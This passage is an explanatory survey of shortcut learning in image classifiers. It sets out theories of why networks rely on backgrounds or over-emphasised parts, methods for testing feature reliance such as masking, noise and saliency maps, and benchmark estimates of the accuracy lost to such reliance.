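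Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption that pictures of the same kind hardly vary. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures, for each pair of pictures, how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. The kernel divides what the network has to learn into separate patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss, the error remaining in a pattern after training time t is proportional to e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1, then when the network has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern, 63% of the error in the second remains.

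Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, patterns that match large groups of similar pictures tend to have the larger eigenvalues. If most ships in the training set are at sea, the network learns that pattern first. Its advantage also remains after training has finished. In a simplified case, where the average pictures of the groups have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the size of the final weight for a group is

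weight = share / (variation + share)

Here "share" is the group's share of the training set, and "variation" is the average variance within the groups. If the variation is 0.5, a group of ships at sea that makes up 45% of the pictures gets a weight of 0.47, and a group of ships in dry dock that makes up 5% gets 0.09. With no variation, both weights would be 1.

This result does not depend on the max-margin effect, because squared error penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. Lim and colleagues conclude that the max-margin effect cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. In their experiments with a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the background. In a ResNet-18, a "shortcut label" for each picture matched the leading patterns better than the correct label did. However, the researchers chose the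 shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this comparison is not fully independent. The proofs cover only linear networks and idealised groups. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that a group with a longer average picture speeds up learning but receives a smaller final weight, so the speed of learning does not always predict a feature's final influence.

### Can later training undo an early lead?

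Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game in which each training picture is a player with two strategies. One strategy mainly trains a part of the network that detects the core feature, and the other mainly trains a part that detects the shortcut. A picture's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. If every step uses the whole training set, all the pictures end up with the shortcut strategy. If each step uses a small random batch, they all end up with the core strategy, because a batch can by chance contain enough pictures with that strategy to give them a good payoff.

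Li and colleagues compared the two methods on images of handwritten digits in which colour matched the class 90% of the time. Both reached 100% training accuracy. On the i.i.d. test, accuracy was 97.10% when training used the whole training set and 98.06% when it used batches of 128. The images' gradients still grouped mainly by colour after training with the whole set, but grouped by digit after training with small batches.

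The theory assumes that separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut have already formed, and that every picture has exactly one feature of each kind. It also predicts less reliance on shortcuts than occurs in practice. Developers routinely train image classifiers on small batches, and the classifiers still take shortcuts. Li and colleagues suggest this may happen because the core strategy's advantage shrinks as the network memorises noise, and because heavy early reliance on the shortcut is hard to reverse.

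Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, directly tested how much early training matters. They added textures to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and early in training they varied how often the texture matched the class. They then continued training on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the class. The table gives average accuracy on test pictures whose texture pointed to the wrong class.

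| Early match between texture and class | Before further training | After 1 pass through the data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Classifiers relied less on a texture if it was unreliable early in training, but a single pass through pictures rich in the shortcut removed most of the benefit. This suggests that training a ship classifier on varied backgrounds at the start will not help for long if the later pictures all show the sea.

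In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues froze trained networks and trained only a simple classifier on their features. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 56.9% when the texture matched the class only as often as chance, 44.9% when it matched 75% of the time and 11.4% when it always matched. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%, as the last exceptions disappeared, which fits the large influence of exceptions in the gradient formula. Degrading the pictures did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class perfectly, with accuracy at 5.6%. These textures are artificial overlays, so the percentages may not carry over to natural backgrounds.

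### Where in the network the shortcut forms

A network could fail on a ship in dry dock because its early layers never learned to detect hulls, or because they detect the hull but the last layer doesn't use that information. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured both effects. They trained some networks on clean pictures, in which the shortcut gave no information about the class, and others on skewed pictures, in which it nearly always matched the class. They also trained hybrids, in which some layers learned from clean pictures and the rest from skewed ones.

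On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained on clean images had an error rate of 2.1% on clean test images, compared with 18.2% for one trained on skewed images. When only the last layer was trained on skewed images and the earlier layers on clean ones, almost none of this extra error appeared. When only the last layer was trained on clean images and the earlier layers on skewed ones, about a third of the extra error remained. The earlier layers trained on skewed images had therefore kept much of the information about the bird, and a last layer trained on clean images could use it.

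Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features, that deep layers mostly forget core features, and that no single layer is responsible for the shortcut. The finding about forgetting is the more consistent one. In the networks they fine-tuned on strongly skewed data, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting. The layers that encoded the spurious feature varied more. A small transformer encoded a watermark mainly in the second and third of its six blocks of layers, but the ResNet-18 encoded the Waterbirds background most strongly in its fifth block. The study covered watermarks, backgrounds and a correlation between gender and hair colour, but not over-emphasised parts, for which the pattern may be different.

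### Why a network learns some parts and not others

A car can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs show all of them. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies classes like this, where any one of several features is sufficient, and calls such data "multi-view". Its theory is the best available explanation of over-emphasised parts, because it does not require the neglected part to be weaker evidence or the favoured part to be spurious.

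In the simplest version, each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. Of the car pictures, 80% show both, 10% show only the wheels and 10% show only the headlights. The random starting weights favour one feature, say the wheels, and the network quickly learns to use it. It then classifies 90% of the car pictures correctly, and (1 − p) for these pictures falls towards zero. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn to use headlights, so it memorises those pictures by their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but accuracy on new pictures is 90%, because the network fails on cars that show only headlights.

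Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for many classes. If a fraction μ of all pictures shows only one of the two features, a single network has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random weights, has an error rate of at most 0.01μ. In the simple version, each network has an even chance of learning the headlights, so the chance that none of ten networks learns them is about one in a thousand.

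Real networks behave much as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.9%. Saliency maps showed that the individual networks used different parts of the same cars. Training the sum of ten networks as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size. A possible reason, based on the gradient formula, is that networks trained as a sum share one value of p, so when some of them have learned the wheels, the signal to learn the headlights shrinks for all ten. A single ResNet-34 trained to match the ensemble's outputs reached 73.7%, which indicates that one network can learn more features than it does in ordinary training.

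Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether photographs contain several sufficient features. They took an intermediate layer of a trained network and trained new networks on only an eighth of its channels, each of which responds to different features. In one case, this reduced the accuracy of single networks from 79.1% to 76.9%, but the accuracy of the ensemble only from 82.6% to 82.2%. On artificial data without a multi-view structure, ensembles had no clear benefit. The theory may also help explain why the fifty ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained scored almost the same on the i.i.d. test but differed on altered pictures. Networks that have learned different sufficient features would behave this way.

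The proof applies only to a two-layer convolutional network with a large number of classes, and it assumes that the features have nothing in common with one another. The experiments are indirect, since none of them measured the errors caused by hiding the wheels or headlights in real photographs.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to training with unlabelled pictures in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*. They prove that ordinary supervised training can have an error rate of up to 50% on pictures that show only one feature. With FixMatch, the network labels some of its own training pictures and then learns from heavily altered copies of them. In their model, a network trained this way learns every feature. Their saliency maps for a single ResNet-50 highlight a wheel in one picture of a car and a mirror, headlight or door in others.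 This supports the idea that a car has several sufficient features, but also suggests that one real network can learn more of them than the simple model allows.

The multi-view theory and the availability theory make different predictions about the horse's ear. If random starting weights are responsible, some copies of a network will over-emphasise the ear and others the muzzle or the legs, and averaging the copies should help. If the ear is over-emphasised because it is the most available part, every copy will over-emphasise it, and an ensemble will fail on a hooded horse as a single network does. The sea is likely to be more available than the hull whatever the starting weights, so an ensemble would probably rely on the sea too.

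## How can one tell which features a classifier relies on?

Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from experiments that change one thing in a picture and record whether the classifier's answer changes. For example, an experimenter can hide a horse's ear and check which copies of a network fail, to find out whether all of them over-emphasise the ear or only some do. The main alternative is a saliency map, which requires no editing but is easier to misread.

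### Four ways to change a picture

| Change to the picture | If the classifier keeps the label | If the classifier drops the label |
|---|---|---|
| New background, same object | It does not need the usual background, but that background may still be enough on its own | It relies on the background |
| Same background, no object | The background is enough on its own | The background is not enough, but may still contribute |
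| One part covered | It does not need that part | It needs that part, even though the rest of the object is visible |
| One part alone | That part is enough on its own | That part is not enough, but may still carry too much weight |

ImageNet-9, a benchmark of edited photographs, uses the two background tests. Spurious ImageNet uses real photographs that show a suspected background without the object. The sufficient input subsets method searches for a small set of pixels from which the classifier still assigns the same label.

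A classifier can pass one test and fail another. The ship classifier that gave sea and hull a weight of 3 each recognised the ship in dry dock but also accepted the empty sea, so changing only the background would not have revealed its reliance on the sea. Covering parts one at a time can similarly miss a reliance on two parts. Suppose a horse classifier gives the ear and the muzzle a weight of 3 each, ignores everything else and subtracts 2.5. It still recognises the horse with either part covered, scoring +0.5, but fails with a score of −2.5 when the horse turns its head away and hides both.

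The tests also differ in what counts as a mistake. Confidently labelling a picture of empty sea "ship" is an error, though an unconfident "ship" may only mean that the classifier had to choose something from its list. But "horse" is a reasonable answer to a picture of a horse's ear, so the covering test is more informative for parts.

### Edited pictures look unnatural

A classifier may fail on an edited picture because of the edit itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) gives the example of a dog in its owner's arms. Blacking out the owner should show whether the classifier uses people as evidence, and blacking out the dog's snout should show whether it depends on the snout. However, a black patch also adds sharp edges and a dark shape that the training pictures did not contain.

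To measure this effect, they blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and ran a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. It labelled a masked picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and its labels were wrong whether the squares covered the most important regions, the least important ones or random ones. When half of every picture was blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton".

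Vision transformers avoid the problem because they don't need a complete grid of pixels, as convolutional networks do. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It can work with any set of tokens, so the experimenter can leave out those for the hidden patches. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested this way usually kept its original answer or switched to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half of the squares blacked out also helped, but a retrained network may no longer depend on the feature that the experimenter wanted to test.

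A control is useful when neither solution is available. If a classifier fails when a black patch covers the horse's ear but not when the same patch covers part of the flank, the patch alone does not explain the failure. Pasted objects need a similar control. An experimenter who pastes a cut-out ship onto a car park should also paste it onto a different picture of the sea. Only the extra loss of accuracy on the car park should be counted as reliance on the background.

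### Noise on the object or on the background

Random noise disturbs a region of a picture without erasing it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used it to compare how much classifiers depend on objects and on backgrounds. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and paid workers to outline the object and visible attributes such as ears, manes and wheels. They then tested each classifier with noise only on the object and with noise only on the background.

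If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

RFS ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies, given their average. Suppose one classifier scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, and another scores 60% and 40%. Both gaps are 20 points. The first classifier averages 80%, so its gap could be at most 40 points (100% against 60%), and its RFS is 0.5. The second averages 50%, so its gap could be as large as 100 points, and its RFS is 0.2. Without this correction, a classifier that tolerates noise well would seem to treat object and background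 almost alike, simply because noise hardly affects its accuracy.

On average, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. For ships, however, several networks were often more sensitive to noise on the background. The test may still understate reliance on the sea, because noise leaves the water's average colour roughly unchanged.

RFS treats the whole object as one region, so it cannot detect an over-emphasised part. A horse classifier that relied entirely on the ear would get a high RFS, since noise on the horse also covers the ear. Detecting the problem would require adding noise to one part at a time, using the outlines of ears and manes.

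### Labelling core and spurious regions

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature and mark where it is. Singla and Feizi (2021) instead used a network to find candidate features when they produced the core and spurious labels in *Salient ImageNet*, described earlier. They chose a ResNet-50 trained on adversarially perturbed images because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 features. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average strength by its weight for the class and kept the five features with the largest products.

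Crowdsourced workers then looked at the five pictures that activated a feature most strongly, along with heat maps of where it responded and copies altered to amplify the feature. The altered copies helped when a heat map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers decided by majority vote whether the feature belonged to the main object (core) or to a separate object or the background (spurious). Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues with no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

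After the vote, the feature's heat map serves as a mask on other pictures of the class, so nobody has to draw outlines. One can then test any classifier by adding noise to the masked regions. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Comparing the drops for different core regions could point to an over-emphasised part.

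*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. The label depends on the class as well as the feature, so a feature that responds to mountains is core for "volcano" but spurious for "marmot".

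They also used the labels to analyse the adversarially trained network's errors without adding any noise. For each of 324 classes with both kinds of feature, they compared the pictures that the network had wrongly put in the class with those it had rightly put there. In 101 classes, the core and spurious features pulled in opposite directions:

- In 84 classes, the wrong pictures had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than the right ones, so the spurious features hurt. For example, what looked like a cloudy sky led the network to label a fireboat "airship".
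- In 17 classes, the wrong pictures had stronger core features and weaker spurious ones, so the spurious features helped to identify the true members of the class.

Singla and colleagues report that spurious features hurt 85% of the time in these classes, although their counts give 83%. They also describe an image where a flame helped the network recognise a matchstick that was mostly out of frame, and they advise against removing spurious features without looking at each class.

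This analysis covers one network and leaves out the 223 classes in which the two kinds of feature did not have opposite effects. It also includes only pictures that the network wrongly assigned to a class, so a failure to recognise a ship in dry dock would not count as an error caused by the missing sea.

The same labels can be used to test how classifiers perform when the usual background is missing, without editing any pictures. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly they activated that class's spurious features. For otters, pictures with prominent water came at the top and otters on land at the bottom. The researchers then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures of each class. For all 89 models, accuracy was 10% to 30% lower when the spurious cues were absent.

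Unedited photographs have no black patches or pasted edges, but they can differ in more than the feature being tested. An otter on land may also be in an unusual pose, so the absence of water may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. In 15.7% of the classes the gap was reversed, with lower accuracy when the feature was present. For example, accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2% lower in pictures that prominently showed the rest of the car, presumably because the car is evidence for other ImageNet classes.

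### How a saliency map works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to compute saliency maps for convolutional networks. For the class "horse", it works as follows:

1. The network processes the picture as usual. Its last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each feature, for example 14 by 14, which records how strongly the feature responds at each location.
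2. The method computes how much a tiny increase in each of these numbers would raise the horse score.
3. It averages these slopes over each feature's grid, which gives one importance weight per feature.
4. It multiplies each grid by its feature's weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the picture and displays it as a heat map.

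If A_k(i, j) is the response of feature k in cell (i, j), y is the horse score and Z is the number of cells, steps 3 and 4 are

weight_k = (1/Z) × Σ over all cells of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ over all features of weight_k × A_k(i, j))

For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map closely resembled one made by covering each patch in turn, and took far less computation. But the grid is coarse. Each of its 14 columns covers 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide, so a horse's ear may occupy only one or two cells. The zero in step 4 also hides any evidence against the class.

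The addition in step 4 causes a more basic problem, because it merges all the features at one location into a single number. Suppose that in one cell on a yellow cab, a colour feature and a shape feature both have a strength of 2. One classifier gives colour a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 1, and another does the reverse. Both heat maps show 8 in that cell. If someone paints the cab white and the colour feature falls to 0, the first classifier's total drops to 2 and the second's to 6. So when both features occupy the same pixels, one can tell which of them a classifier relies on by changing the picture, but not from the original heat map.

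A saliency map also cannot highlight something missing from the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network then frequently labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, even though the missing square caused the error. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the prediction to the most influential training pictures and the regions that mattered in them. Similarly, a map cannot highlight the missing sea around a ship in dry dock or the hidden ears of a horse in a hood.

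Saliency maps can also look alike when classifiers behave differently. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with object outlines to a similar degree in networks with very different RFS values. The maps were more useful for finding possible shortcuts. The researchers looked for pictures with little saliency on the object and identified water and coasts as possible shortcuts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds.

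Averaging each part's influence over many pictures makes it easier to compare parts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* did this for 100 pictures of Chihuahuas. The eyes had the most influence on a standard network, and there was no significant difference between the ears and the head. These are averages per pixel, so a small part can rank above a larger one that contributes more in total. A high rank also does not show that the classifier would fail without that part.

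### What it means when an ear lights up

A heat map that highlights a horse's ear may not show that the classifier relies on the ear, because the features at that location may also describe other parts of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found that this happens in pretrained vision transformers. In a transformer, each image patch can draw on information from every other patch at each layer, so by the last layer the features at the ear may also describe the legs.

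The researchers divided pictures of birds into parts and extracted a list of numbers for each part from a network. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each list to predict attributes such as beak shape or wing colour. Their measure, part specificity, compares how well different parts predict the same attribute:

part specificity = average score using the matching parts − average score using the other parts

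The score is mean average precision, with a maximum of 1. If the numbers for the wing describe only the wing, they should predict wing colour much better than the numbers for the head do. A low part specificity could also reflect a real correlation, since a bird's head and wings often have similar colours. To rule this out, Aniraj and colleagues compared two kinds of masking. Late masking passes the whole picture through the network and keeps only the features at the part's location. Early masking blocks the rest of the picture from the start, so it cannot influence the part's features.

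| Network | Pictures | Part specificity, late masking | Part specificity, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| DINOv3 | Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| MAE | Birds | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| MAE | Faces | 0.061 | 0.241 |

DINOv3 and MAE both learned from images without labels. With late masking, DINOv3's features for a bird's head predicted wing attributes almost as well as its features for the wing did. Early masking gave higher part specificity in all seven networks that the researchers tested both ways, although the difference was small for MAE on birds. With late masking, the representation of one part therefore contained information about the rest of the object.

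A highlighted ear could thus mean that the classifier relies on the ear, or that the features at the ear's location summarise the whole horse. An ear that is not highlighted is also inconclusive, because information about it may have spread to features at other locations. The study predicted attributes such as wing colour and did not examine class labels or Grad-CAM maps, so it does not show how often a highlighted ear would mislead someone in practice.

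To test whether the classifier needs the ear to recognise the horse, one has to remove the ear from the picture before the network processes it, because deleting the ear's features from the last layer would also delete any summary of the horse. If the classifier still recognises the horse, it did not need the ear, whatever the heat map showed. If it fails, but still recognises the horse when an equally large patch of the flank is missing, there is good evidence that it over-emphasises the ear.

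## How much does reliance on backgrounds damage accuracy?

Estimates of the accuracy lost to reliance on backgrounds range from about 6 percentage points to more than 60, depending mainly on how large the object is and how misleading the background is. The estimates cover two kinds of error. A classifier may miss an object in an unusual setting, such as a ship in dry dock, or it may name the class when only its usual setting is present, such as labelling empty sea as a ship. If a port used the classifier to count ships, the first error would lower the count and the second would raise it.

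### Familiar animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-tagging service photographs of cows. The service tagged a scene in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measures the problem with pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background. The paper trains a convolutional network on pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest, then tests it on pictures from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras in the same region.

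| Test pictures | Error, familiar cameras | Error, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background cut the gap from 22 points to 11, so the background probably causes part of it. But cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large scene, and new cameras differ in lighting, angle and distance as well as scenery. The gap did not shrink in relative terms, since the error rate more than doubled in both rows. Beery and colleagues estimated that a network would need twenty times as many training pictures of a species to do as well at new cameras as at familiar ones. *WildIng* (2026) combines the collection with pictures from African savanna to test wildlife models across regions.

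### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background more cleanly with a dataset called ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table shows the results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would score about 11%.

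| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Moving an object to a random background lowered both networks' accuracy by about 20 points. Much of this loss also occurred in the control, where the new background came from the object's own class. The extra loss with a background from a random class, which measures reliance on the background, was 6.0 points for the network trained on ImageNet and 14.3 for the other. Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, this extra loss ranged from 6 to 14 points with ImageNet training and from 13 to 22 with training on the nine classes. They could not explain why ImageNet training helped so much. Training with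 more classes reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, and adding pictures made no noticeable difference.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network choose the background's class. One insect background made it label 52% of the objects from other classes as "insect". These figures come from searching thousands of backgrounds for the most misleading one for each object, so they show the worst case rather than the damage to expect in ordinary photographs.

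The same researchers also estimated that a network needed the background to classify 35% of the pictures. They counted pictures that the network classified correctly before editing but misclassified when the object was placed on a random background. This comparison doesn't control for errors caused by the editing itself, so 35% is probably too high. The accuracy on backgrounds alone may also be slightly inflated, because the filled-in area can reveal the size of the missing object. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on these background-only pictures.

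Swapping an object's background can lower accuracy by removing helpful evidence or adding misleading evidence. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) found both effects in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, which tested networks on the same objects against matching, mismatched and plain white backgrounds. The shallowest network did better with a matching background than with a white one, so the scene was helping it. Covering mismatched backgrounds with random noise improved accuracy, so those scenes had been misleading the networks.

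### When the background alone triggers the class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for backgrounds that are enough on their own to produce a label. They started with the products of feature strength and weight that add up to a network's score for one class, say "hummingbird". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of numbers varies, to these products across the training pictures of hummingbirds. This splits the score exactly into separate contributions:

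score = constant + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

One contribution was high for pictures with a bird feeder, which appeared in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. The researchers checked what a contribution responded to by starting from a plain grey picture and adjusting its pixels to increase that contribution. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently classified it as "hummingbird", they suspected that the network relied on the feeder.

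A researcher then looked at ten candidate features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The Spurious ImageNet test set covers 100 of these features, with 75 photographs for each.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm:

- In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a class to pictures outside it. An empty bird feeder becomes a "hummingbird", and graffiti becomes a "freight car". An ordinary test set may contain no empty feeders, so its accuracy score will not reveal the problem.
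- A spurious shared feature appears in two classes but more often in one of them. Jets of water occur in pictures of fireboats and of fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". These errors can show up in an ordinary test, because the fountains are already in it.

The error rates can be very high. One large network, a ConvNeXt-L, labelled more than 70% of handwriting pictures as "quill", although none contained a quill. For "puck", the error rate reached 100% on ice hockey pictures without a visible puck. The network had apparently never learned to recognise a puck, because pucks are very small or not visible in the training pictures.

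These percentages do not estimate how often such errors occur in everyday use, because the team only kept photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong. In a smaller check, the researchers collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, of canals and buildings, and of US flags, without using a classifier to select them. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". That network is weak, with 57% accuracy on ImageNet, but its false alarms on these pictures show that the problem is not only a product of the selection.

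Agricultural classifiers can also succeed on images that don't show the object. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment on eight collections of plant photographs. The experimenters trained four convolutional networks on whole pictures and tested them on 20-by-20-pixel squares taken from the corners and the centre. Most squares showed little or nothing of the plant or disease to be identified.

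| Collection | Classes | Chance | Accuracy on the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50% | 85.6–92.4% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 51.3–55.0% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 9.1–19.1% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% |

Accuracy was above chance in six of the eight collections, with chance calculated as if all classes were equally common. But if half of a collection belonged to one class, a network that always predicted that class would score 50% without using the background. Dalal and colleagues report that uneven classes explained part of the effect but not all of it. The test also does not measure how much accuracy a farmer would lose in a new field, since a network that can classify images from the soil alone may still use the leaf when both are visible.

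In the new part of their study, from November 2026, they looked for neurons whose responses to the squares matched a describable visual property, such as texture or edges. Matches were most common for a set of sugarcane pictures, where reliance on context was moderate (40.5% of the pairs tested), and least common for cassava pictures, where reliance was high (19.2%). One therefore can't judge how strongly a classifier relies on the background by counting its clearly interpretable neurons.

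### Small and off-centre objects

The objects in ImageNet photographs are usually central and fill about half of the frame on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when the objects are smaller or off to one side. To build their test, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the rectangle around each object, used software to fill the hole, and pasted a shrunken copy of the rectangle onto either the original background or a random one. The table gives results for a ConvNeXt-Base network, which scored 85.9% on the unedited pictures.

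| Share of the picture | Position | Original background | Random background | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | centre | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 |
| 25% | corner | 76.5% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| 14% | centre | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 |
| 14% | corner | 70.1% | 46.5% | 23.6 |
| 6% | centre | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 |
| 6% | corner | 50.1% | 15.0% | 35.2 |

An object's size affects the accuracy loss much more than its position. Shrinking a central object from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth tripled the loss from a random background, while moving it to the corner changed the loss by only a few points and sometimes reduced it. The same rectangle appears in both background columns, so its visible edges and the detail lost in shrinking cannot explain the whole difference. They may still make the network rely more on the background than it would with a natural photograph of a small object.

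Fatima and colleagues placed animals from ten classes, nine of them dog breeds, on especially misleading backgrounds, such as canals from gondola pictures and courts from volleyball pictures. When the animal was in the corner and filled a quarter of the picture, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 79.8% on the original backgrounds to 17.0% on the misleading ones. Some of these pictures may have had two defensible labels, because the researchers could only remove objects that ImageNet's annotators had marked, and parts of a gondola or a volleyball may have remained in the background.

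### What share of the errors comes from the background?

A fall in accuracy after a change of background does not show what caused each error. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) therefore tried to classify the errors of eighteen CLIP models. These models learn from pictures paired with captions, and can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class whose short text matches it most closely.

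For each wrong answer, they divided the image into regions of similar content, blocked the model's access to one region at a time and measured how much the match with the chosen class fell. If the regions that mattered most lay outside the object, they called the error background-driven. Otherwise, they asked GPT-4o whether the right and wrong classes looked alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do. If so, they called the error fine-grained.

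The COVAR benchmark uses an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in twenty settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, and to vary size, viewpoint and other properties. The table shows results for OpenAI's original ViT-B/16 model. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share.

| COVAR pictures | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Fine-grained, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all pictures |
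|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% | 7.5% |
| New backgrounds, object rescaled | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 25.4% |

Classifiers make more errors by confusing similar classes than by relying on the background, but the reverse is true when the objects are smaller. Changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy sharply, to 26.1%, but barely changed the share of errors caused by the background.

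Agarwal and colleagues use the same method to criticise CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to test the effect of unusual backgrounds. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but backgrounds caused a similar share of the errors in each, 6.2% and 7.3%. As a share of all pictures, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. This increase accounts for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two sets' error rates.

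These rates probably understate the damage because the method, like a saliency map, cannot identify a missing background as the cause of an error. If a model would recognise a duck on water but mistakes it for a similar land bird on a lawn, the method counts a fine-grained error rather than a background-driven one. This may be one reason the new backgrounds lowered the model's average accuracy by 23.8 points while background-driven errors affected only 7.5% of the pictures. Another possible reason is that the editing model altered some objects.

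### Models that answer questions about pictures

Large vision-language models, such as GPT-5, answer questions about pictures in words. They do not have to choose from a fixed list of classes, but they still make both kinds of background error. In examples from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

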